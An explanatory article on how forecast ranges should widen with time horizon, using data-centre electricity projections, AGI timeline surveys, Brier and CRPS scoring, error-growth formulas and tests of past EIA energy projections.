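# How the precision of forecasts should fall with time horizon in AI policy and lab planning

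## What horizon and precision mean in a forecast

A forecast is a statement about a quantity or event that nobody can observe yet. Its horizon is the time between when someone makes it and the date it is about, so a forecast made in December 2026 about December 2036 has a horizon of ten years. Its precision is how narrowly it specifies the answer. Forecasts generally become less reliable as the horizon grows, so a careful forecaster states distant ones less precisely. Deciding how much less precise to be is harder, and people who plan for artificial intelligence (AI) have to do it.

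A legislature needs time to draft and pass a law, and a company needs time to build a safety programme. Both then have to deal with AI systems that did not exist when the work began. Electricity suppliers face the same difficulty. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that models energy demand, reports in *Energy demand from AI* that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while the wider energy system takes longer to plan and build. Utilities therefore have to commit before they know which data centres will open, and they are already doing so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) reports that forecasters in Texas expect annual electricity demand there to more than double between 2025 and 2035, and that US utilities' five-year spending plans grew by 20% in a year.

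### Five statements about one number

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's main model run, its Base Case, implies roughly 1,200 TWh in 2035. That figure is a projection, meaning the result a model gives under stated assumptions, which here concern server shipments, efficiency and limits on supply.

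A newspaper might shorten this to "data centres will use 1,200 TWh in 2035", which would be a point forecast, meaning one given as a single number or date. This is a stronger claim, even though the number is the same, because the writer now vouches for the assumptions as well as the arithmetic. The UN climate panel (IPCC) makes the same distinction in its glossary, *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, where a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely".

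The IEA also describes three other futures. In its Lift-Off Case, AI adoption is faster, supply chains are more resilient, and electricity use exceeds 1,700 TWh. In the High Efficiency Case, use reaches about 970 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, with slower adoption and local bottlenecks, it levels off at around 700 TWh. These futures are scenarios, which have no probability attached unless the author states one.

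A target is a number that somebody wants. If a group of governments resolved to keep data centres' electricity use below 1,000 TWh in 2035, that figure would mostly reflect what they want and would be weak evidence of actual use. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook, warns that businesses frequently confuse forecasts with goals and often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

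A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might give "an 80% chance of between 700 and 2,050 TWh in 2035" (the figures are illustrative). If the forecaster issues many 80% intervals and only half of them contain the outcome, the intervals were too narrow.

Readers easily mistake a range of scenarios for a prediction interval. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a reference figure of 649 TWh for American data centres in 2030. The researchers then changed their assumptions one at a time. Assuming fewer equipment installations lowered the figure to 578 TWh, and assuming higher idle power and utilization of AI servers raised it to 782 TWh. Combining the adjustments, with some additional uncertainty, produced outer bounds of 521 and 843 TWh. This procedure doesn't assign a probability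 to the true figure falling between the bounds, so a reader who treats them as an 80% interval is assuming that probability. There is reason to be wary of that assumption, because estimates in this field change a lot. The Electric Power Research Institute, an independent US research body, now expects data centres to use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030. Its estimates are about 60% higher than those of two years earlier, according to Marshall (2026) in *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

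A central estimate can also stay nearly the same while the beliefs around it change. The IEA projected 945 TWh for 2030 in its 2025 report and 950 TWh in its 2026 update. Between the two, it came to see aggressive growth before 2030 as less likely because of bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment. It also came to see higher growth after 2030 as a real possibility.

### Scoring forecasts that carry probabilities

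Once forecasts carry probabilities, their users can score them. The usual measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no questions, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the stated probability and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all of these numbers.)

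The penalty for confident misses matters most on long-range questions, where confidence is hardest to justify. Suppose a forecaster assigns 90% to each of a batch of long-range events and only 60% of them occur. The average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Answering 60% would have scored 0.24.

Two different virtues lie behind a good score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate what will happen from what will not, beyond the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, who call resolution "discrimination", set out how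 the pieces fit together:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty here is the score of a judge who always states the base rate. It reflects how hard the questions are, whoever answers them.

Suppose there are 100 questions and the event happens in 30 of them. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.21. A skilled forecaster gives 20 of the questions a 90% chance, and 18 of those events happen. The same forecaster gives the other 80 a 15% chance, and 12 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.12. A third forecaster sorts the questions the same way but says 100% and 0%. The resolution is still 0.09, but overconfidence adds 0.02 to the score, making it 0.14.

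Calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. Muehlhauser (2019) notes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Resolution usually falls as the horizon lengthens, because the clues that let the skilled forecaster pick out those 20 questions become less useful. The best attainable score then rises from 0.12 back towards 0.21, and a forecaster who recognises this will move every answer closer to the base rate of 30%. Precision usually falls in this way on yes-or-no questions.

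The base rate has to match the forecast's horizon. If an event has probability p each year, and the years are independent, its probability over n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, illustrate this with a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly risks mistakenly get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Over ten years, the same yearly chance gives a little under 10%.

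### Two ways to be less precise

A less precise forecast can have a wider probability distribution, or it can consist of several probabilities or distributions because the evidence does not single one out. The width of a single distribution is its spread, and several probabilities or distributions held at once form a set of probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wants to estimate how much electricity the world's data centres will use in 2026 and in 2035. With one distribution, the forecaster centres the estimates on 560 and 1,200 TWh and widens the spread for the later year. With a set, the forecaster keeps two distributions, one for the case where shortages of chips and grid connections persist, and one for the case where they clear and energy-hungry uses such as video generation spread quickly. The figures below are illustrative and use lognormal distributions, in which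 errors multiply instead of adding.

| | One year ahead (2026) | Ten years ahead (2035) |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, 80% interval | 520–600 TWh | 700–2,050 TWh |
| Chance of passing a threshold | 10% (above 600 TWh) | 30% (above 1,500 TWh) |
| Set: 80% interval if shortages persist | 510–590 TWh | 650–1,240 TWh |
| Set: 80% interval if shortages clear | 530–610 TWh | 1,160–2,200 TWh |
| Set: chance of passing the same threshold | 5% or 17% | 2% or 60% |

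At one year, the two distributions in the set overlap almost completely, so a planner could use either of them or the single distribution. At ten years they barely overlap. Each is narrower than the single distribution, but one gives a 2% chance of passing 1,500 TWh and the other gives 60%. Their average is 31%, almost exactly what the single distribution gives. A planner who hears only "about 30%" cannot tell whether it is one broad judgement or an average of two contradictory accounts. If it is an average, it may be worth paying to find out which account is right before building anything. People disagree about whether a forecaster can ever stop at the set or must always average in the end.

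Uncertainty about the probability of a rare event also grows with the time horizon. If the evidence only places the yearly risk between 1% and 5%, the gap at one year is four percentage points. Compounded over ten years, the risk is between about 10% and 40%, a gap of about 30 points.

The closest thing to a measurement of the two components for AI comes from a panel of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked panellists for quantiles as well as best guesses, which let them divide the total variation in the forecasts. Uncertainty within each expert's own answers made up 49% of it, and disagreement between experts made up 51%. For example, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for more than half of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter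 expected less than 10%. Disagreement on a panel is not quite the same as one person holding several distributions, since some of it may come from carelessness or different readings of the question. Still, a planner who consulted only one of these experts would have seen only about half of the variation.

### False precision and its opposite

False precision is stating a forecast more exactly than its evidence supports. The familiar form is giving too many digits. Giving too narrow an interval is the same mistake, and it does more harm because an interval looks like an honest admission of uncertainty.

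Surveys about when advanced AI will arrive cannot support a date precise to a single year, even when their results are reported that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had given 2060, and rewording the question without changing the definition can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

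Reporting a forecast as a single year can also leave out most of what the forecasters said. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. AGI here meant, roughly, a commercial system that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all useful non-physical work, and the experts were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. These dates assumed that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives, as a rough estimate, only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

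A long-range forecast needs an exactly worded question and an answer as wide as the evidence requires. Vague wording doesn't fix false precision, because it leaves a forecast that nobody can check. Muehlhauser compares old forecasts that people can still check with others that they can't. One from 1987 predicted that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The decimal may well have been more precise than the evidence justified, but the question was clear enough for people to check the answer. Nobody can check a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, because it didn't define "reliable".

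The opposite fault is a range so wide that it rules nothing out. "Between 100 and 10,000 TWh in 2035" will almost certainly be correct, but it would not change anyone's plans. A wide range can still be useful if it excludes some outcomes. The IEA's cases for 2035 run from about 700 to over 1,700 TWh, and even the lowest is more than 40% above use in 2025. A planner who trusted that range could not size the whole grid from it, but could rule out flat demand and start on the capacity that every case requires.

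A planner has to decide how wide a forecast should be at a given horizon, and on what evidence. With enough past forecasts of the same kind, the planner could calibrate the intervals by widening them until they contained the outcome as often as they should. But Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come due, and that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, clearly specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. The width of a ten-year AI forecast therefore has to rest on an assumption about how errors accumulate, checked against fields where long-range forecasts have already come due.

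## How fast errors grow: the basic arithmetic

The simplest assumption about how errors accumulate is that each year brings an independent shock whose effect never fades. Statisticians call this a random walk. Coal prices come close to one. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the inflation-adjusted price fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. For a random walk without a trend, the best point forecast at every horizon is today's value, and only the range around it widens with time.

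### When shocks add up

Let s be the typical size of one year's shock (its standard deviation). Some shocks cancel others, so the total error is typically smaller than the sum of their sizes. The variances, or squared sizes, add up, so after h years the error variance is hs² and the standard error, or typical size of the error, is s√h. Quadrupling the horizon therefore doubles the error. Nau calls this the square-root-of-k rule in *Notes on the random walk model*. A forecaster can use it to calculate the error at every horizon from the one-step error alone.

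Most quantities in a long-range plan also have a trend, which the forecaster has to estimate from the past. A mistake in the trend repeats every year. If the record contains n yearly changes, the estimated trend is their average, and the variance of that average is s²/n. Over h years the mistake grows h times as large, which makes its variance h²s²/n. Future shocks are independent of the past shocks that distorted the estimate, so the two variances add:

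error variance = s²(h + h²/n)

If s = 0.10 and n = 10, with the quantity in natural logarithms, a typical shock is about 10%. One year ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (1 + 0.1) and the standard error is about 0.105. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) and the standard error is 0.447. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 40) and the standard error is 0.775. The two terms in parentheses are equal when the horizon matches the length of the record. Beyond that point, error in the estimated trend contributes most of the variance, and the standard error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

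An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors on either side of the central forecast. Because the errors are in logarithms, this means multiplying and dividing the central forecast by a factor, which here is 1.14 at one year, 1.8 at ten and 2.7 at twenty. A central forecast of 100 for twenty years ahead therefore has an 80% interval of about 37 to 270. Ignoring the uncertainty in the trend would narrow the interval to 56 to 177. A longer record, with 40 past changes instead of 10, reduces the twenty-year standard error from 0.775 to 0.55.

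The forecaster usually has to estimate s as well. Farmer and Lafond show that the errors then follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution. With ten past changes, the multiplier for an 80% interval rises from 1.28 to 1.38, which raises the twenty-year factor from 2.7 to 2.9.

A common shortcut is to fit a straight line to past data and draw a band of constant width around it. This is valid only if every departure from the line is temporary, so that a bad year has no effect on the level ten years later. Farmer and Lafond compared this method with a random walk with a trend, using data on technology costs. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

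### When errors level off

Some quantities return to a mean. If a fraction φ of any departure from the mean survives into the next year, the error variance at h years is s²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). The teaching page *Forecasting Methods* gives this formula alongside the random walk's hs². As h grows, φ²ʰ shrinks towards zero and the standard error approaches a ceiling of s/√(1 − φ²), because old shocks fade as new ones arrive.

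The table gives standard errors for s = 0.10 under four assumptions. For simplicity, the forecaster in the last two rows knows the mean and φ exactly.

| | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, no trend | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Random walk, trend estimated from 10 changes | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
| Returns to a mean slowly (φ = 0.95) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
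| Returns to a mean quickly (φ = 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

All four rows give the same error at one year, but at fifty years the largest error is ten times the smallest. You therefore can't tell from a good record of one-year forecasts which row applies. Slow return to a mean is especially hard to distinguish from a random walk, because the two are still close after five years and few records are long enough to contain many independent twenty-year stretches.

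Forecast errors in chaotic systems also reach a ceiling, but for a different reason. Although these systems follow fixed laws, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially at first. If errors double every two days, a starting error equal to 1% of the system's natural variability grows to the full range in about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds less than seven days.

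Errors eventually stop growing because two states can't differ by more than the system's range allows. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* quotes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who proposed in 1969 that two nearly identical states of some fluids would end up "differing as greatly as randomly chosen states" within a finite time. Two randomly chosen states typically differ by √2 times as much as one state differs from the long-run average. Once states differ that much, a detailed forecast would have errors about 40% larger than a forecast of the average.

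Lorenz's proposal also implies a limit that better measurement cannot remove. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) explains how such a limit can arise. If errors grow faster the smaller they are, and the rate rises steeply enough, the forecastable period stays finite even as the starting error shrinks towards zero. Meteorologists have long put this limit at about two weeks for weather. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes that figure, though a limit could still exist. The study used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts and got skilful results to at least 33 days. This shows that such starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would still have to find them in advance.

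### Yes-or-no events

For yes-or-no questions, how error changes with the time horizon depends on whether they are about a state on a given date or an event at any time before it.

The question "Will this export restriction be in force in 2036?" is about a condition that can change in either direction. Suppose that in any year the government has a 14% chance of lifting the restriction if it exists and a 6% chance of imposing it if it doesn't. Over the long run, the restriction is in force 30% of the time, which is the base rate. If it is in force today, the chance that it will be in force h years from now is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8ʰ, which is 86% at one year, 53% at five, 38% at ten and 31% at twenty. If it is not in force today, the chances are 6%, 20%, 27% and 30%.

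Both sequences end at the base rate of 30%, though the forecast that starts high passes through 50% on the way. For rare events, the base rate is a better long-range forecast than 50%, which people sometimes offer as a neutral answer about the distant future. If an event has a base rate of 5%, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always answering 5% gives about 0.05 (lower is better).

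The probability of a nuclear war before 2036 depends on the risk in each year until then. If the yearly probability is p, the probability of a war within h years is 1 − (1 − p)ʰ. Suppose the evidence supports a value of p between 0.5% and 2%.

| Horizon | If p = 0.5% | If p = 2% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 18% | 13 points |
| 50 years | 22% | 64% | 41 points |
| 100 years | 39% | 87% | 47 points |
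| 300 years | 78% | 99.8% | 22 points |

The range widens for about ninety years and then narrows, because the event eventually becomes nearly certain under either rate. Precision therefore does not always fall with horizon, and a forecaster can be more precise about whether the event happens within 300 years than within 100. This is of limited use to a planner, because the date of the event remains just as uncertain.

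Averaging possible yearly rates before compounding them is a mistake. If 0.5% and 2% are equally likely to be the true rate, their average is 1.25%, which compounds to a 72% chance of the event over a century. Compounding each rate separately gives 39% and 87%, which average to the correct answer, 63%. The first figure is too high because compounding a fixed average doesn't account for the fact that a long stretch without the event makes the lower rate more likely.

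The late narrowing also depends on the risk staying constant. If the annual risk starts at 2% and falls by a twentieth each year, the cumulative probability never rises above about a third, however long the horizon. People who agree about the next decade may therefore still disagree about the next three centuries if only some of them expect safeguards to improve.

### What happened when researchers tested the rules

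The formulas cover only part of the uncertainty. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* distinguishes four sources: random shocks, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past will continue. Standard time-series software generally accounts only for the random shocks. The trend formula also accounts for uncertainty in one estimated parameter. Only comparing forecasts with real outcomes can show how much the rest matters.

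**Technology costs.** Farmer and Lafond tested the trend formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated a trend from the preceding five yearly changes in cost and forecast every later year for which they had data, up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool the results.

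The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as h + h²/n, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year. This assumption barely changes the one-year errors, so a forecaster who checked only those would have had no warning of the larger errors at longer horizons. In the worked example above, the one-year standard error stays at about 0.10, but the ten-year figure rises from 0.45 to 0.59 and the twenty-year figure from 0.77 to 1.04.

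The 63% is less certain than the growth pattern. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the forecast errors, but estimating the carry-over from the individual cost records gave about 25%. The higher figure may also reflect other problems, such as changes in the trends. They also dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so the remaining trends may look steadier than they would have in advance.

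They found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this. Longer estimation periods, up to the sixteen years they tested in detail, reduced the errors about as much as the model predicts.

Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relationship. On that line, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year has a volatility, s, of about 0.10, and one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year has an s of about 0.40. Forecasts of fast-improving technologies therefore need wider ranges even at short horizons, which matters for anyone extrapolating AI capabilities.

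A forecast with a wide range can still support a decision. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and an s of 0.15. With the 63% carry-over, their parameters give a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, compared with $0.82 in 2013, and a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.13. The top of that interval is more than fifty times the bottom, but the forecast gave only about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which was low enough to justify planning for cheaper solar power.

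Switching to another simple model does little to reduce these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on trends over time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production. The two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases, so agreement between them does not count as two independent confirmations.

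*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) forecasts averages, such as average yearly growth over the next 50 years. If yearly shocks are independent, they cancel out more over longer horizons, so the forecast range for the average narrows. The paper's 67% interval for average yearly growth in US output per person narrowed from 1.1 to 3.0% over ten years to 1.5 to 2.4% over fifty.

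The range for the level of output, by contrast, widens with the horizon. Compounding those growth rates puts output per person after ten years at 1.12 to 1.35 times its starting level, so the top of the range is about a fifth above the bottom. After fifty years the range is 2.1 to 3.3 times, and the top is more than 50% above the bottom. The long-range forecast is therefore more precise than the short-range one about average growth, but less precise about the level of output.

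Averages do not always become easier to forecast over longer horizons. The interval for average population growth widened from 0.6–1.0% over ten years to 0.4–1.3% over seventy-five, because population growth has had long swings that do not cancel quickly. For the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to combined inputs), the main method gave intervals of nearly constant width. Müller and Watson also built a more conservative version, which keeps its stated coverage across a wide range of possible persistence, and its interval widened from 0.1–1.8% to between −0.6 and 2.4%.

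Economic records are too short to test such forecasts properly, so Müller and Watson tested the methods on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average of the next 130. A method that treated each day's departure from the mean as temporary worked for stock returns, where its 67% intervals contained the outcome 67% of the time. For interest rates, which can drift for long periods, its 67% intervals contained the outcome only 11% of the time, compared with 65% for the cautious method. This is good evidence that the wrong assumption about persistence can make an interval very unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country's growth will behave as before, because it comes from half-year forecasts in markets.

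Müller and Watson illustrate that second problem with data that stop in 1946. The volatile decades before then imply a 67% interval of 0.1 to 3.7% for average US growth per person from 1947 to 1992. Growth averaged 2.1%, and post-war volatility would have implied a narrower interval of 1.3 to 2.4%. The structural break, a change in the process itself, made the original interval too wide. A rise in volatility would have made it too narrow, and the formula gives no way to tell which to expect.

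**Economic forecasts up to 50 years ahead.** *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) is the broadest of the three tests on economic data. It uses 136 yearly series, most starting in the 1870s, that cover ten variables in up to 18 countries. Six models, each starting with 48 years of data, produced 68% intervals for each series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The table shows how often the intervals from three of the models contained the outcome, as a median across series.

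| Variables | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tend to return to a mean (such as output growth and inflation) | Constant mean | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| | Gradual return to a mean | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Tend to wander (such as interest rates and real exchange rates) | Constant mean | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| | Gradual return to a mean | 55% | 40% | 31% |
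| | Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

Simple models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years when they matched the variable's persistence. But coverage varied widely around the medians. For wandering variables at 25 years, the random walk's coverage was below 39% in a quarter of the samples and above 84% in another quarter. Lunsford and West still judged the random walk tolerable, partly because outcomes fell fairly evenly across the forecast distribution. They found no well-calibrated model at 50 years.

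Choosing the model with the widest intervals to be safe also makes forecasts worse when a variable returns to a mean. For such variables, the random walk's ten-year intervals were typically 6.6 times as wide as the constant-mean model's. Lunsford and West scored the intervals with a penalty that rises with both width and misses. The random walk's penalty was about three times the constant-mean model's at ten years and five times at twenty-five.

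The 136 series provide less evidence than it might seem. Each has at most ten non-overlapping ten-year periods to forecast, four of 25 years and two of 50. Countries also share wars and depressions, so their series are not independent. The failure at 50 years is a reason to be cautious about any rule at that horizon, but we can't tell from these data how much wider the intervals should have been.

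### Choosing a rule

A planner should first identify whether the forecast is for a level, an average, a state on a date or an event before a date. The planner should then judge how long shocks last, using records of similar quantities if their own record is short. If two rules fit the record equally well, the gap between their long-range intervals is part of the uncertainty. In the table, s is the size of a one-year shock, n is the number of past changes and h is the horizon in years.

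| What the forecast is about | Rule | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A level that wanders without a trend | Standard error s√h | An overlooked trend |
| A level with an estimated trend, such as a technology's cost | Standard error s√(h + h²/n), or up to about 1.4 times that at long horizons if shocks carry over | A short record, or a trend that changes |
| A quantity that returns to a mean | Standard error rises to s/√(1 − φ²) and stops | The mean itself moves, or the return is too slow to detect |
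| A chaotic system, such as the weather | Errors grow exponentially, then level off; after that, use the historical distribution | Trusting detail from a simulation past that point |
| An average growth rate | Range narrows roughly with 1/√h if yearly shocks are independent | Long swings in growth, which can make it widen |
| Whether a state holds on a given date | Move from today's state towards the base rate | Moving towards 50% instead |
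| Whether an event happens before a given date | Compute 1 − (1 − p)ʰ for each plausible p | Compounding an average p, or assuming that the risk stays constant |

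## Measuring error growth from past energy projections

The formulas for error growth require assumptions about how large a typical shock is and how long it lasts. A forecaster with a long enough record can instead measure how large past errors were at each horizon. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which is the statistical agency of the Department of Energy and separate from the IEA, has one of the best records. It has published an *Annual Energy Outlook* almost every year since 1982, with projections of American energy production, use and prices.

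The main model run in each outlook, long known as the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force. It is therefore a projection, but many people plan with it as if it were a forecast. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) treated it as a forecast and tested several ways of putting a range around it. The paper's main tool was the empirical prediction interval, which uses the errors of earlier forecasts to set the range around a new forecast at the same horizon. Meteorologists use this method to draw the cone around a hurricane's expected track. The method works only if future errors resemble past ones.

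### Building a range from past errors

Suppose a planner wants a range for US coal consumption ten years ahead. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the projections in every outlook since 1994 with what happened. By 2021, the ten-year projections from 19 outlooks had come due. (EIA counts from the year before publication, so its "ten years" ends about nine years after an outlook appears.) For each one, the planner calculates the relative error:

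ε = projection / outcome − 1

A positive error means the projection was too high. The error was −11% for the 1994 outlook, +20% for 2000, +78% for 2007 and +126% for 2011. The planner repeats the calculation at every horizon and keeps the errors for each horizon separate, because pooling them would hide how they grow with the horizon.

Relative errors are lopsided because a projection can be too high by any percentage but can't be more than 100% too low. Projecting twice the actual price gives an error of +100%, while projecting half of it gives −50%. Kaack and colleagues therefore used the log error for prices, ln(projection / outcome), which is +0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. They kept relative errors for amounts of energy. Neither measure works for a quantity that passes through zero. EIA reports an average miss of 487.5% for net petroleum imports, largely because the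 United States went from being a net importer to a net exporter. Measuring that error in barrels would be more useful.

The planner then has to decide whether to centre the errors by subtracting their median, which is +37% for the 19 coal errors. A planner who leaves the errors as they are assumes that new projections will also be too high. Subtracting the median keeps the new projection as the central estimate and uses past errors only to set the width of the range around it. The planner can use the resulting list of errors directly or replace it with a normal distribution that has the same standard deviation.

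The last step is to apply the errors to the new projection. An error of ε implies an outcome of projection / (1 + ε), or projection × e^(−ε) if ε is a log error. The table starts from a ten-year coal projection of 100 units and uses EIA's figures to apply each of the four methods that Kaack and colleagues compared.

| Method | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Past errors, not centred | 73 | 50–112 |
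| Past errors, centred on their median | 100 | 61–191 |
| Normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors (0.413) | 100 | 65–212 |
| Normal distribution with the standard deviation of past ten-year changes in coal use (0.234) | 100 | 77–143 |

In the third row, an 80% range covers errors of up to 1.28 × 0.413 = 0.53 in either direction. Dividing 100 by 1.53 and by 0.47 gives a range of 65 to 212. The upper end is so high because the divisor is getting close to zero. With log errors, the same method would give 69 to 146. Log errors are therefore safer whenever errors are large, even if the quantity isn't a price.

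The fourth method needs only the history of the quantity itself, not past forecasts. This makes it useful for new subjects, which have data but few forecasts whose target dates have passed.

### Scoring a range

Counting how often a range contains the outcome would favour very wide ranges, so a score has to penalise width as well as misses. Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which can be written as

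CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster isn't punished for honest uncertainty. Lower is better. For a point forecast the second term is zero and the score is simply the size of the error.

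Suppose three forecasters predict a quantity. The first predicts 100, the second gives equal probability to 95, 100 and 105, and the third gives equal probability to 80, 100 and 120. If the outcome is 120, the average distance from it is 20 for all three. Subtracting the credit for spread, which is 0, 2.2 and 8.9, gives scores of 20, 17.8 and 11.1. If the outcome is 101, the scores are 1, 1.4 and 4.8. The widest forecast does best when the outcome is far from the centre and worst when it is close. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution they believe.

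The interval score serves the same purpose for forecasters who give only a range. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. The multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of a miss, here 2/0.2. If the outcome is 120, an interval of 95 to 105 scores 10 + 10 × 15 = 160, and an interval of 80 to 125 scores 45. If the outcome is 101, the scores are 10 and 45. The narrow interval has the better (lower) average score only if misses of that size happen less than about 23% of the time.

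### Testing the methods on 18 quantities

Kaack and colleagues applied the four methods to 18 quantities, including oil, gas, coal and electricity prices, fuel production and energy use by sector. They set the ranges using data from 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009 because EIA had revised its Reference case that year without revising the scenarios. They ranked the methods by average CRPS at horizons from two to nine years.

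The normal distribution built from past errors scored best on 9 quantities and was first or second on 14. The centred list of past errors was best on 4, the normal distribution built from past changes on 3 and the uncentred list on 2. Differences between the leading methods were often tiny. For natural gas consumption, the scores of the two normal distributions differed by 0.2%, and adding one year of data reversed their order. A planner can therefore choose between the leading methods mainly for convenience.

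Each outlook also contains scenarios with different assumptions, such as higher oil prices or slower economic growth. The researchers took the highest and lowest values from these scenarios in each year, added the Reference case, and gave all three equal probability. The normal distribution built from past errors scored significantly better than this three-value forecast on all 18 quantities. On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios.

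EIA never claimed that the scenarios would contain a given share of outcomes. It usually changes only one or a few assumptions at a time, while in reality many things go differently at once. The researchers therefore also tried a more generous reading, in which the farthest scenario was only one standard deviation from the Reference case. The best empirical method for each of the 18 quantities still did significantly better on all except petroleum consumption, where the confidence was 74%.

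**Comparison with simple forecasts.** Assuming no change from the latest value gave smaller errors than the Reference case on 10 of the 18 quantities, partly because several quantities stopped following their earlier trends during the period. A straight line fitted to the last seven years of data significantly beat the Reference case on 8 quantities, but the researchers picked seven years because it worked best in the test period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known.

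**Correcting for bias.** Adjusting the Reference case for its median past error made it less accurate for every quantity except coal production and residential energy use. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) helps explain why. It found that outlooks from 1982 to 2000 tended to underestimate energy consumption, whereas 81% of projections in EIA's later comparison overestimated it. The bias in energy intensity (energy used per dollar of GDP) also reversed. Early projections were consistently too low, while 96% of those in the later comparison were too high. Correcting for the early bias would therefore have made the later errors larger.

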